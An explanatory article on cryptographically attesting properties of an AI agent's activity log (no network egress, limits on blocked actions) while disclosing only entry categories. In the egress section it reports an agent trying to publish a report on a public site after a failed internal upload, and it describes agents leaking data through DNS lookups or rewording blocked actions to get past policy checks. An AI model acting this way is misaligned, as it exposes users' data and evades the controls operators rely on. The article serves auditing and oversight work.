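# Attesting to properties of an AI agent's activity log while disclosing only entry categories

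## Activity logs, commitments and the statement being signed

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks actions, such as reading a file or calling a web service, and the surrounding software carries them out. The activity log is the ordered record of those actions in one run or period. An attestation over the log is a signed statement that the whole log meets some condition, such as that the agent sent nothing out over the network. Category disclosure lets others check this statement without seeing the full log. The signer commits to the whole log with a single cryptographic hash, discloses only each action's type and whether it went ahead, and keeps the file names, addresses and data private. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check the condition.

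As of late 2026, no single standard defines the whole scheme. Its parts come from older cryptography, research papers from 2026, and Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most internet standards. The scheme assembled from those parts and the eight-entry run that goes with it are both illustrations.

### What an agent's log contains

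Published designs differ on which events get a log entry. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) log every discrete step: a tool call, a decision at an approval gate, a request to another agent, or a side effect such as a database change. For each step, the recorder stores the action the model proposed, the verdict of any policy check, any human approval, the command that actually ran, what changed as a result, the sources the agent had consulted, the versions of the code, and who delegated the task. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because model providers may forbid customers to log it. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, Emirdag (2026) asks for entries only for "material" actions, such as payments, contracts and access to regulated data. (SCITT is an IETF architecture for registering signed statements with an independent log.) A claim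 about "every entry" therefore covers far fewer of an agent's steps under Emirdag's profile than under *Agent Flight Recorder*.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes the log format closest to what category disclosure needs. Each record has a readable action type and outcome, and a tool call's record holds a hash in place of the parameters. A session opens with a start record and should end with a close record. The seven action types would need to be finer, since a file read and a network connection both count as a "tool_call" and only the tool's name distinguishes them. A simple claim needs only two outcomes, so the draft's five would need to be merged. "Denied" becomes blocked, while "success", "failure" and "timeout" become allowed, because the agent was able to attempt the action. "Escalated", for an action passed up to a human, fits neither. The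 draft expired on 29 September 2026 and is not a standard.

### The example run

The run has eight entries, numbered 0 to 7. Each has a category, an outcome and a payload. The payload contains the details that stay undisclosed.

| Entry | Category | Outcome | Payload (undisclosed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | session open | – | agent version, enabled tools |
| 1 | file read | allowed | file path |
| 2 | process start | allowed | program and arguments |
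| 3 | file write | allowed | file path, content written |
| 4 | network connection | blocked | destination address, data to send |
| 5 | file read | allowed | file path |
| 6 | process start | blocked | program and arguments |
| 7 | session close | – | entry count, duration |

The issuer (the party that signs) wants to sign two claims about this run. Claim A is "no network egress", meaning that no data or connection leaves the environment in which the agent runs. Claim B is "at most two blocked actions".

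The first three columns are enough to evaluate both claims. Entries 4 and 6 are the only blocked ones, so claim B holds exactly at its limit. The only logged network connection is entry 4, which the environment blocked, so claim A also holds if the program started at entry 2 opened no connection of its own. Whether claim A covers such a connection depends on its wording.

### Operator, issuer and verifier

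Companies already make statements of this kind. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives the example "a person approves every external email" and finds such claims in system documentation, procurement answers and incident reports. Customers, auditors or regulators may later want to check them.

The obvious check is to read the log, but the operator has good reasons to refuse. Even the short run above includes the names of files and programs, and an outside address. A long run has thousands of entries, whose payloads can contain customers' data and internal procedures. VeritasActa's *Commitment-Based Receipts*, a code repository for signed agent records, describes the same problem for a regulator, who needs to know that the trail is intact when the full trail exposes business logic and potentially personal data. Showing the log to one customer may also break a promise of confidentiality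 to another.

Even handing over the log would not show that it is unaltered. Emirdag objects that operators can change logs they control. A verifier who receives a file in March cannot tell whether it is the same file that existed in January.

An attestation involves three roles, and one party may fill more than one of them. The operator deploys and directs the agent, the issuer signs the attestation and answers for it, and the verifier is any third party that checks it. Emirdag makes the operator the issuer, reasoning that the operator is responsible for the agent in law and contract. Emirdag also adds an independent custodian who holds the records, and lists auditors, regulators, insurers and counterparties among those who rely on them. The issuer could instead be a hosting company that runs the agent's environment, or an audit firm that has read the log under a confidentiality agreement.

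The choice of signer affects what the signature is worth, because an operator that signs is vouching for itself. An operator's signature is still better than the agent's. In Sharif's draft the agent signs the records with its own key, which is fine for showing where a record came from, but an agent cannot pay damages or lose a licence.

### Hashes, salts, commitments, trees and signatures

A hash function turns any string of bytes into a short one of fixed length. SHA-256, the usual choice in designs for agent logs, outputs 32 bytes. Changing one character of the input gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Anyone who holds the hash can therefore check whether the data has changed by hashing it again and comparing the results.

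A hash hides its input only if the input is hard to guess. If the payload of entry 4 is an IPv4 address, there are only about 4.3 billion possibilities, and one graphics card can hash them all in seconds and find the match. Sharif's draft has this weakness because it defines the hash of a tool's parameters as a plain SHA-256, so anyone who can guess the parameters can confirm the guess.

The cure is a salt, a random string that the issuer generates afresh for each entry and hashes together with the payload:

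commitment = SHA-256(salt ‖ payload)

The sign ‖ means that one string follows the other. The result is a payload commitment. A verifier who does not know the salt cannot test guesses about the payload against the commitment, and the issuer cannot later produce a different payload that matches it. To open the commitment, the issuer reveals the payload and the salt, and the verifier hashes them and compares the result with the commitment. VeritasActa uses this formula and derives every salt from one master secret to avoid storing thousands of salts, but anyone who steals the master secret can open every past commitment.

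A Merkle tree reduces the eight entries to one hash. The issuer first computes a leaf for each entry, a hash that takes in the entry's category, outcome and payload commitment (designs differ on the exact format). Call the leaves L0 to L7 and the hash function H. The issuer hashes neighbouring leaves in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains:

- P = H(L0 ‖ L1), Q = H(L2 ‖ L3), R = H(L4 ‖ L5), S = H(L6 ‖ L7)
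- root = H( H(P ‖ Q) ‖ H(R ‖ S) )

If the issuer later relabels entry 4 from "blocked" to "allowed", L4 changes, and so do R, H(R ‖ S) and the root. The issuer therefore cannot change any entry beneath the root without changing the root.

The tree also allows short proofs that a single entry is in the log. To show that entry 4 lies under the root, the issuer supplies L5, S and H(P ‖ Q). The verifier combines these with L4 and checks that the result matches the root. This list of hashes is called an inclusion proof, and it grows by one hash each time the log doubles in size. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, built a log of this kind for agents on personal computers and measured proofs of 448 bytes, or fourteen hashes, at 10,000 entries.

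Many agent logs instead use a hash chain, in which each entry includes the previous entry's hash. The last hash fixes the whole log, as a tree's root does. A chain would work equally well for claims A and B, because the verifier receives the category and outcome of every entry and recomputes everything. The tree becomes useful when a dispute requires the issuer to open only entry 4 to someone who does not have the other entries.

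A digital signature links the root to its issuer. The issuer keeps a private key, which is needed to sign messages, and publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. In the example, the signed message contains the root and claims A and B. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but it cannot show that the log is complete or that entry 5 was a file read.

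### Where the parts come from

The basic layout is almost thirty years old. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, Schneier and Kelsey (1999) wanted to protect a log on a machine that an attacker might later capture. Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out a format in which each entry holds a readable entry type, the encrypted data, a hash-chain link that covers both, and an authentication code over that link. The machine derives a fresh key for every entry and destroys the old one, so an attacker who later takes over can neither decrypt nor forge earlier entries.

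Storing a readable type beside encrypted data, with one hash chain covering both, is already close to category disclosure. But Schneier and Kelsey used the type to decide which entries a "moderately-trusted verifier" could get the keys to. The authentication codes depend on a secret shared by the logging machine and a trusted machine, so the verifier had to ask the trusted machine whether the log was authentic, and a member of the public could not have checked anything alone.

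Their threat model was also milder than the one an attestation must guard against. They assumed the machine was honest until it was captured, and said plainly that nothing protects the entries written afterwards, because the machine "will write to the log whatever the attacker wants it to write". But an operator that signs claims about its own agent has had control since entry 0.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach applied trees to tamper-evident logging in 2009. Zhang reports that their design needs only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events. Certificate Transparency then put Merkle-tree logs into everyday use. It records the certificates that identify websites in public append-only logs, which now cover billions of certificates. Unlike earlier designs, it allows public checking. Anyone with the root and a proof can check that a certificate is in a log and that the log has only grown,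 without a shared secret.

Salted commitments to individual fields come from digital credentials. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), also known as SD-JWT or RFC 9901, standardised a way to disclose individual elements of a signed token. The token contains salted hashes, and its holder reveals the values and salts of only the chosen elements, so a person can prove their age without showing their address. VeritasActa applies this method to chained agent logs, but it commits to the action and decision fields as well as the others, so a verifier cannot count blocked actions until the operator opens those two fields entry by entry. Category disclosure leaves both fields readable from the start and hides only the payload.

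### The logging duty and data minimisation

European law gives some operators a further reason to keep such logs. Under *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it reaches the market, and monitoring its operation. The Article lists particular fields only for remote biometric identification, and it contains nothing about hashes, signatures or tamper evidence. The enacted text also imposes no duty to follow recognised standards, although Sharif attributes one to the Article's second paragraph.

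The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, has a principle of data minimisation, which limits the use of personal data to what the purpose requires. An operator that logs thoroughly, restricts access and deletes on schedule may well satisfy both laws, because Article 12 requires only relevant events to be logged and governs what a system can record, not what the operator shows to outsiders. VeritasActa therefore overstates the conflict when it says that readable records satisfy Article 12 but violate minimisation, while omitting fields does the reverse. Tension arises when an outsider wants evidence, because the details that make a log informative are often personal. Lawmakers have left both duties in place. Article 2(7), as amended in July 2026 and reproduced by the Future of Life Institute (2026), provides that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR, apart from two narrow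 exceptions.

Several 2026 designs use commitments to limit how much personal data operators keep. *Mandato* (2026), a system for enforcing signed mandates on agents, commits to sensitive argument values so that the operator can disclose them later without retaining personal data in bulk. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorisation service for agents, the operator erases old payloads, and the chain of decisions stays verifiable because it covers only digests of the payloads. Hashed records can still fall under the GDPR. Sharif warns that audit records may contain personal data "even in hashed form" and tells operators to have an erasure process for them.

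None of this logging duty applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, postponed it to these dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, under Annex III, which lists areas such as hiring and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they belong to a regulated product, under Annex I, which covers medical devices among others

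Much of the technical literature still gives August 2026, including Sharif's draft and Zhang's paper, which appeared before the change. The old date is easy to keep repeating because it is still correct for the Act in general. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the amendment, in force since 27 July, did not change the general application date. Zhao points out that whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or on the product it belongs to, so many agents will never come under Article 12. The pressure on their operators to attest comes from customers and auditors.

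## Wording a claim that can be checked

Customers usually hear a claim like "our agent sends nothing outside", which nobody can check as worded. Zhao calls a claim auditable only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. An auditor must also be able to obtain the records.

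The definition comes from accounting. Before accepting an engagement under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits, a practitioner asks whether suitable criteria exist and whether the evidence can be obtained. Zhao applies the same questions to a firm's claim that a person approves every external email. The auditable version covers only emails that had an attachment and that the agent sent to external addresses in March 2026. Each email must fall within a permission that a signed-in person approved beforehand and that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. The agent's log, the authorization server and the mail gateway each provide a record. This version is weaker than the original claim because it excludes emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch of emails.

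Zhao allows three verdicts:

- Contradicted: the records establish that an action within the claim's scope broke the policy.
- Supported: evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope, and each one complied.
- Undecidable: anything else, in which case the auditor names the missing record.

In the email example, one message without a permission contradicts the claim for all of March. Another message has no permission on file, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour, so the verdict on that message is undecidable.

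A predicate is the yes-or-no condition that an attestation asserts of the log, not of the run. If the predicate is false, the log contradicts the claim about the run, assuming the issuer does not invent violations against itself. If it is true, the verifier still needs evidence that the log holds every action in scope, which Zhao proves the audited party's own records cannot supply. The signed sentence should begin "the log with this root contains", unless the issuer can point to a record of the same actions made by a party it does not control.

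The disclosed fields limit which claims a verifier can check. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a policy depends on a field that no relevant entry records, the policy is undecidable however many entries the log has. A verifier who sees only categories and outcomes cannot check "no connection to an address outside the EU", which requires the payload, or "the agent revealed no customer's identity", which requires someone to judge the content.

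The issuer's commitment must include the policy version. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* has a field for it, but version 1.0 leaves that field out of the entry's hash, so anyone able to edit the log could change the policy version without detection. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft, includes an optional "epoch" identifier in the hashed record and forbids operators from keeping the same identifier after the model or policy changes. If an operator changed its policy on 10 March, a claim about March should name both versions.

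The issuer should also settle the wording before the run. Otherwise it can read the log first and pick whichever version of the claim is true. For example, it could count two blocked actions and then set the limit at two, in which case meeting the limit would mean little.

### What counts as network egress

At least two predicates could stand for claim A, "no network egress":

- No network entry: no entry has the category "network connection".
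- No allowed network entry: no entry has both the category "network connection" and the outcome "allowed".

Because of the blocked connection at entry 4, "no network entry" is false of the example run and "no allowed network entry" is true.

The right choice depends on whether the customer cares about leaks or about the agent's conduct. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. A classifier that reviews the agent's actions stopped it. Nothing leaked, but a customer might well want to know about the attempt. Since egress concerns what leaves, claim A should exclude blocked attempts and claim B should cover them.

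Ignoring blocked attempts is safe only if the block came before anything left. A program normally looks up a host's address in the domain name system (DNS) before connecting, and an agent can leak a secret by writing it into the name it looks up. Anthropic's documentation for the sandbox in Claude Code, its coding agent, describes a proxy that checks the hostname against a list of allowed domains before looking it up. If the name has only local addresses, the proxy then refuses the connection. A log could therefore correctly show a blocked connection even though a lookup had gone out. A lookup that leaves the environment should count as egress and have its own entry.

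**Calls to a remote model.** Claude Code runs on the user's machine but, according to Anthropic, sends all prompts and model outputs over the network to reach its model. Docker warns users of its agent sandbox that a policy allowing only package repositories would also block the agent's access to its model. For agents like these, a claim of "no network egress" is literally false from the first step. This traffic matters because the next prompt can include text the agent has read from a file. To make the claim accurate, the issuer can run the model inside the environment or list the provider's host as an exception.

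Loopback traffic, which a machine sends to itself, should not count as leaving the environment unless a local program forwards it to another machine. For example, the Claude Code proxy runs on the user's own machine, so a sandboxed command's outbound connection starts with a local step. The category should therefore depend on the connection's final destination. A connection to another machine on the company's internal network counts because it leaves the environment.

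If the agent's software logs only its own tool calls, it misses any connection opened by a child process, such as entry 2's program. The operating system applies Claude Code's sandbox to shell commands and every process they start, so a log kept at the proxy could include their connections. The built-in file and web tools and local MCP servers (add-on programs that supply more tools) run outside that sandbox. Anthropic's remedy is to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine.

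The policy version should also specify the sandbox settings. The sandbox is off by default, and if it cannot start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. Claude may also retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, in some modes without anyone's approval. Even the strictest settings show only what the agent could do, so Zhao treats a claim about a past period as undecidable when the only evidence is a configuration.

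If a sub-agent runs in the same environment as the agent, its actions belong in the same log and under the same claim. If it runs elsewhere, the request to it is egress, and its later actions belong in another log.

**Synchronised folders.** Entry 3 is an allowed file write. If another program copies that folder to a cloud server, the data leaves without the agent opening any connection, and the predicate stays true. Category labels cannot solve this unless writes to such folders have their own category. A better solution is a policy that bars the agent from writing to any synchronised folder. Delayed egress also arises in software development, where Anthropic's classifier blocks a commit that would send secrets outside the repository when the code later runs, even if the commit doesn't trigger the run. This requires access to the action's content, which a verifier of categories lacks.

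Filled in for the example run, with an invented policy, claim A becomes:

| Element | Claim A |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Network policy N-1, version 3: no outbound traffic except to the model provider's listed host; no synchronised folder writable; no retries outside the sandbox |
| Actions | Connections and lookups by the agent, its sub-agents in the environment and every process they start |
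| Period | From session open (entry 0) to session close (entry 7) |
| Record and writer | The committed activity log; a proxy that all outbound traffic must pass writes the network entries |
| Decision rule | True if no entry is an allowed network connection or an allowed lookup; model calls have their own category and do not count |
| Out of reach | What the prompts to the model provider contained |

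The short form should then read "no network egress except to the model provider", because a customer may see only that line.

### What a count of blocked actions measures

An action is blocked if something stopped it before any part of it took effect. That excludes an action that started and then failed. The Capsule draft distinguishes more outcomes than the two used here, and they map as follows:

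| Outcome in the Capsule draft | Meaning | Outcome here |
|---|---|---|
| Executed | The action ran | Allowed |
| Blocked | A constraint stopped it before dispatch | Blocked |
| Denied | An operator or policy refused it before dispatch | Blocked |
| Errored | It ran and hit an error; final state unknown | Allowed |
| Timed out | The decision timed out, before or after dispatch | Blocked if before, allowed if after |

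"Dispatch" is the moment the action is sent. Mih records the reason for an outcome and what the operator knows about the effect in separate fields, and the second field distinguishes the two kinds of timeout. This also matters for claim A, because a connection that ended in an error may already have delivered its data, and Mih forbids recording it as though nothing had happened. The draft's August version has a status for effects that were later "reverted". These should still count as egress because the recipient has already received the data.

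The draft has seven further outcomes, several of them for actions awaiting a decision. When an agent asks a person for approval, the request gets a permanent record, and the approved action gets another. If "blocked" meant "did not run", the count would include every request for approval, even those the person granted. Claim B should leave these records out.

Counts from different systems may not be comparable. Microsoft's specification lists four decisions: allow, deny, escalate and warn, where "warn" lets the action through with a flag. It stores the result in a separate optional field whose default is "success", so an entry can show success just because nobody filled the field in.

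Even with the outcomes settled, the number of blocked actions depends on both how often the agent attempted something forbidden and how much the policy forbids. With no policy at all, the count is zero and "at most two blocked actions" is always true. In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the permission prompts of a coding session. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, and the automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. A log of the testers' decisions would show fewer than a sixth as many blocks as a log of the classifier's.

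Configuration has the same effect on a smaller scale. By default, Anthropic's classifier blocks writes to a team's cloud storage until an administrator lists the storage as trusted. A high count can be just as misleading. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the customer's infrastructure. Block counts are useful mainly for comparing runs of similar tasks under one policy version.

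Retries inflate the count. An agent that tries the same forbidden address five times produces five blocked entries, while an agent with the same aim that tries once produces one. Counting distinct actions would be fairer, but it would require disclosing an identifier shared by all attempts at the same action, and someone would have to decide when a modified attempt is a new action. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent whose email is blocked by a policy check. The agent changes the text, and a person approves the second attempt. An auditor cannot tell from the count of one whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way round the policy. For claim B, counting entries is the practical choice because anyone can repeat the count, provided the claim is worded to make clear that retries count separately.

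Claude Code uses limits of this kind. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops relying on the classifier and asks the user to approve actions. According to Anthropic, the total resets when it triggers this fallback, and some denials do not count towards either limit. An issuer who attests to "at most twenty blocked actions" therefore has to count the log's entries and cannot simply sign the product's own counter.

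### How deleting entries changes the answer

Most predicates on a log are universal, existential, or counting predicates. A universal predicate requires every entry to meet a condition, as in "no allowed network entry". An existential predicate requires at least one entry to meet a condition, as in "at least one human approval". A counting predicate compares the number of matching entries with a limit, as in "at most two blocked actions". The first two are special cases of counting, because a universal predicate allows at most zero violations and an existential predicate requires at least one match.

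Suppose an issuer deletes some entries from a log L before committing to it, which leaves a shorter log L′. Write c(L) for the number of entries in L that match a given description. Then:

1. Deletion adds no entries and alters none of those that remain, so c(L′) ≤ c(L).
2. If c(L) ≤ k, then c(L′) ≤ k.

For claim A, the description is "allowed egress other than to the model provider" and k is 0. For claim B, the description is "blocked action" and k is 2. Deleting entries from a log can make either claim true but never false, so omissions can only help the issuer. If the example run had included a third blocked action, leaving it out of the log would have made claim B true.

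A dishonest issuer can avoid having to delete an entry by never writing it. Mih requires a record of every refusal but acknowledges that a verifier cannot check this from the records alone, because they look the same whether a system refused an action without recording it or was never asked to take it.

By contrast, omitting entries can only hurt an issuer who claims "at least one human approval", because deletion can remove the only approval and make a true claim false, but it cannot create an approval. The issuer might instead be tempted to add a false entry, for example by recording an automatic approval as a human one. Mih's format has a flag for this that may be set to true only if a person acted. The example log has no such field, so a verifier could not tell whether the claim is true.

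The two kinds of claim therefore need different evidence. For "at least one human approval", the issuer can open one entry, and the verifier needs assurance that it is genuine but doesn't need to see the others. For claims A and B, no selection of genuine entries is enough, because an omitted entry could make the claim false.

Some predicates fall between these cases. Deleting an email can make "Every external email has an approval" true, while deleting an approval can make it false. "Never three blocked actions in a row" can become false if the issuer deletes an allowed action that stood between blocked ones. For "Fewer than 5% of actions blocked", deleting allowed entries raises the percentage, but an issuer can lower it without deleting anything by having the agent make a few hundred harmless file reads.

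## Committing to the whole log and disclosing categories

Because claims A and B depend on every entry, the issuer discloses each one's category, outcome and payload commitment. If it hid the categories and outcomes too, nobody could check either claim. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), a paper on governing enterprise agents, notes that if an operator hashes everything, no policy can match on anything. For the same reason, nobody could count blocked actions if everything were hashed.

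The tree rules below come from Certificate Transparency, but no published draft defines this exact leaf.

### Building the tree

The issuer builds the tree in three steps, with H standing for SHA-256:

1. For each entry, it generates a fresh 32-byte random salt and computes the payload commitment: C = H(salt ‖ payload).
2. It computes the entry's leaf: L = H(0x00 ‖ index ‖ category ‖ outcome ‖ C).
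3. It combines neighbouring hashes, node = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right), and repeats this until only the root remains.

The prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values 0 and 1. For entry 4, the blocked network connection, the input to the leaf hash is 43 bytes long:

| Field | Bytes | Value for entry 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 1 | 0 |
| Index | 8 | 4 |
| Category | 1 | code for "network connection" |
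| Outcome | 1 | code for "blocked" |
| Payload commitment | 32 | C4 |

The widths are fixed because ‖ joins strings without marking where one ends. Farley (2026), in *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, an Internet-Draft from the company behind VeritasActa, gives the example of joining files before hashing them, where "ab" and "c" produce the same string as "a" and "bc". The salt also needs a fixed length. If its length could vary, an issuer could move one character from the payload into the salt and turn the public address 110.0.0.5 into the private address 10.0.0.5 without changing the commitment.

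The payload also needs one agreed byte form, or an honest issuer may fail to open its own commitment. In *PCM*, a protocol for messages between agents, Ghosh (2026) found that one JSON parser reads the number 1e400 as infinity while another returns an error. Farley uses a canonical form of JSON with sorted keys and no whitespace, while Bindschaedler and colleagues use a deterministic binary encoding. An early version of Farley's draft, however, described signing a hash of the receipt in one section and the receipt's own bytes in others, so two implementations that followed it could have rejected each other's signatures.

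The leaf ties the category and outcome to one particular payload, which the issuer can open if someone disputes the labels.

The index shows where an opened entry belongs. Zhang requires sequence numbers without gaps, so a missing number reveals a careless deletion. Deliberate deletion is harder to detect, because an issuer can drop an entry before signing and renumber the rest.

The two prefixes prevent anyone from passing off an inner node as a leaf. Without them, the node above L0 and L1 is the hash of a 64-byte string. Someone could present that string as the content of a single entry, and four such "entries" would have the same root as the eight real ones. With the prefixes, one hash cannot serve as both leaf and node unless someone finds a SHA-256 collision. In the layout above, leaf and node inputs also differ in length (43 and 65 bytes), so the prefixes are a second safeguard. They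 matter more in a format like Farley's, whose JSON leaves vary in length.

For the example run, the tree is:

- P = H(0x01 ‖ L0 ‖ L1), Q = H(0x01 ‖ L2 ‖ L3), R = H(0x01 ‖ L4 ‖ L5), S = H(0x01 ‖ L6 ‖ L7)
- T = H(0x01 ‖ P ‖ Q), U = H(0x01 ‖ R ‖ S)
- root = H(0x01 ‖ T ‖ U)

The issuer computes 23 hashes in all: eight payload commitments, eight leaves and seven nodes.

Eight entries fill the tree exactly, but most logs won't. Certificate Transparency's rule, which Farley adopts, splits the list at the largest power of two below its length. With nine entries, the first eight form the left side and the ninth stands alone on the right. Everyone has to use the same rule, or they will expect proofs of different lengths. Farley's example is the last entry in a list of five. Its inclusion proof has one hash under this rule, but a program that pads the list to eight expects three.

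Bindschaedler and colleagues instead duplicate the last leaf when the count is not a power of two. Under that rule, a seven-entry log that ends in a blocked action has the same root as an eight-entry log that repeats that last entry. The two logs have different numbers of blocked actions, so claim B could be true of only one of them. The records carry sequence numbers, which would reveal the duplicate, and a signed entry count removes the ambiguity.

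### The signed statement

The issuer signs the root together with the information a verifier needs to interpret it. Filled in for the example, with invented identifiers and times, the message contains:

| Field | Example | Risk if the issuer leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Root | the root computed above | The issuer can produce a different log later |
| Entry count | 8 | The length of the log is open to dispute |
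| Run identifier | run 0417 | A clean run's attestation can stand in for another run's |
| Period | 3 March 2026, 09:00 to 09:12 UTC | Twelve minutes can pass for a month |
| Classification-rule version | C-1, version 2 | The issuer can later redefine "network connection" |
| Policy version | N-1, version 3 | Nobody knows what the environment was supposed to block |
| Predicates | A: no allowed network connection or lookup, model calls excepted. B: at most two blocked entries | The verifier may evaluate a different condition |
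| Results | A: true. B: true | The issuer can say it never vouched for the answer |

The count is more important in a hash chain than in this tree. Farley points out that someone can remove the latest records from a chain and leave every remaining link and signature valid. Those records are likely to be the ones that matter, because operators usually most want to hide recent activity. Farley's remedy is a signed statement of the number of records and the final hash, kept where the issuer cannot rewrite it. A signed root and count give the same protection, as long as the verifier or another outsider has a copy.

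Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a 10,000-entry log. The hash chain alone exposed the tampering at nine of them. It missed tampering with the final entry because no later entry includes that entry's hash. After they added Merkle trees, the verifier detected tampering at all ten positions.

The classification rules determine which actions get which category. If version 1 has no category for a DNS lookup and version 2 does, the same run can produce different logs, and only version 2 supports claim A as worded above. A version number is useful only if outsiders can read the rules it refers to. Farley addresses the same problem for policies by having the issuer publish the policy files at an address that contains their hash, so anyone can check that they are the right files. An issuer could publish its classification rules the same way and sign their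 hash along with the version number.

By signing "true", the issuer makes a statement it can be held to. A root and a list of categories are only data, so the signature is not redundant even though anyone can recompute the result. If the issuer also discloses the list, anyone can expose a wrong result without the issuer's help.

*Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) is the closest published precedent, though it certifies tests rather than activity logs. It describes a signed credential for an agent skill, an add-on that an agent can load. The credential covers two sets of test transcripts, one with the skill and one with a comparator. It contains the Merkle root, number of leaves and leaf hashes for each set, along with the statistics and the decision. A verifier fetches the transcripts, checks them against the roots, recomputes every score and confirms that the decision follows.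 The verifier also checks that the tester registered the skill and committed to the test in the right order, which limits the tester's freedom to choose terms after seeing results. The main difference from disclosing only entry categories is that the verifier has to read the full transcripts.

As of December 2026, no published implementation appears to sign a predicate over a whole agent log while hiding the payloads, though some tools do part of this. cicd-sensor, which monitors automated software builds, produces a summary of each job's behaviour for signing, but it lists network addresses openly. *AIVS* (2026), an Internet-Draft, puts the evidence for a whole agent session into one file that anyone can verify without contacting a server.

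### Disclosure size and the limits of inclusion proofs

Along with the signed message, the issuer hands over one row per entry. Each row is 34 bytes, with one byte for the category, one for the outcome and 32 for the payload commitment. The index takes no space because it is given by the row order. The example run needs 8 × 34 = 272 bytes, and a log of 10,000 entries needs 340 KB. JSON with the hashes in hexadecimal would take about three times as much.

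Signing the whole run once keeps the disclosure small. VeritasActa signs every record separately, at about 500 to 700 bytes each, so 10,000 records would take 5 to 7 MB.

An inclusion proof is far smaller than either, at 448 bytes for most entries in a 10,000-entry log. It is enough for a claim like "at least one human approval" if the entry is true.

The same proof cannot show that something is absent from the log. To prove that entry 4 is in the example tree, the issuer supplies L5, S and T. These three hashes cover the other seven entries but don't reveal whether L5 is the hash of a file read or of an allowed connection to a stranger's server. An issuer that wants to hide one bad entry can supply a valid proof for every other entry. The verifier would notice only by comparing the number of proofs with the signed count.

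A verifier with every row can rebuild the tree directly, so the issuer does not need to supply inclusion proofs. Proofs for all 10,000 entries would together show the same thing as the full list, but they would add about 4.4 MB to the 340 KB of rows.

In PCM, when one agent tells another "the tests passed", it attaches records from a log it cannot write to, each with an inclusion proof. The receiver marks the claim proven, unproven or failed. Because the sender chooses which records to attach, the receiver can never conclude that a record does not exist. Ghosh therefore lists proof of absence among PCM's non-goals.

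In Ghosh's tests, 712 of the benchmark's 926 messages contained lies, and PCM accepted ten of them. In all ten, the sender cited a test run that had passed, but the code had since changed and the tests had failed. To catch these lies, the receiver would have to check that no later failure was on record, which is itself a claim of absence. Ten errors in 712 is a good result for a protocol that checks claims about things that happened, but "no network egress" is entirely a claim of absence.

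Showing every row settles the question for the log, though not for actions that never reached it.

### Choosing and keeping the salts

A salt protects a payload only if nobody can guess the salt. If a graphics card can test every IPv4 address against an unsalted hash in one second, adding a random 4-byte salt raises the time to 136 years. But someone who suspects a particular address can still test it with every possible salt in one second. With a random 16-byte salt, testing even one address this way would take far longer than the age of the universe.

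A long salt doesn't help if it comes from a predictable source. An hour contains only 3.6 billion microseconds, so anyone who knows roughly when the run took place can easily find a salt made from the clock.

Published minimum salt lengths differ. *Selective Disclosure Profile for Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026) uses 16 random bytes. Farley requires at least 16 and recommends 32. *Selective Disclosure for Succession Receipts* (Sabey, 2026), a format for recording how one agent hands authority to another, requires 32 and forbids deriving a salt from the content it protects. Sabey is concerned that anyone could use an unsalted hash to confirm a value with very few possibilities, such as true or false. For an agent's log, 32 bytes is an easy choice because the salts stay with the issuer and don't make the disclosure larger.

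Each entry needs its own salt. In the example run, entries 1 and 5 are both file reads. If both read the same file and the issuer reused the salt, C1 and C5 would be identical and every verifier would see the repetition. Opening entry 1 would also reveal the salt for entry 5, letting anyone test guesses about entry 5's file path.

**Deriving salts from a master secret.** Storing 10,000 salts takes only 320 KB, so a master secret mainly helps operators with thousands of runs a day. VeritasActa computes each salt with HMAC, a hash function that also takes a secret key:

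salt = HMAC-SHA256(master secret, "commitment-receipt:{sequence}:{fieldName}")

Revealing one salt does not help anyone find the others. But the label contains no run identifier, so an operator that restarts its numbering with every run would produce the same salts. Adding the run identifier to the label prevents this.

A thief who steals the master secret gets the salts but not the payloads, so each commitment becomes as weak as an unsalted hash. Short payloads are the most exposed. The thief can easily guess an IP address, but can recover a long email only by guessing its text or by also stealing the stored payloads. VeritasActa recommends keeping the secret in dedicated security hardware.

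An operator that loses the secret and has no backup can never open another commitment made with it. VeritasActa uses this to answer requests to erase personal data by having the operator destroy the secret and keep the chain. In category disclosure, the root and the results of claims A and B would also survive the secret's destruction.

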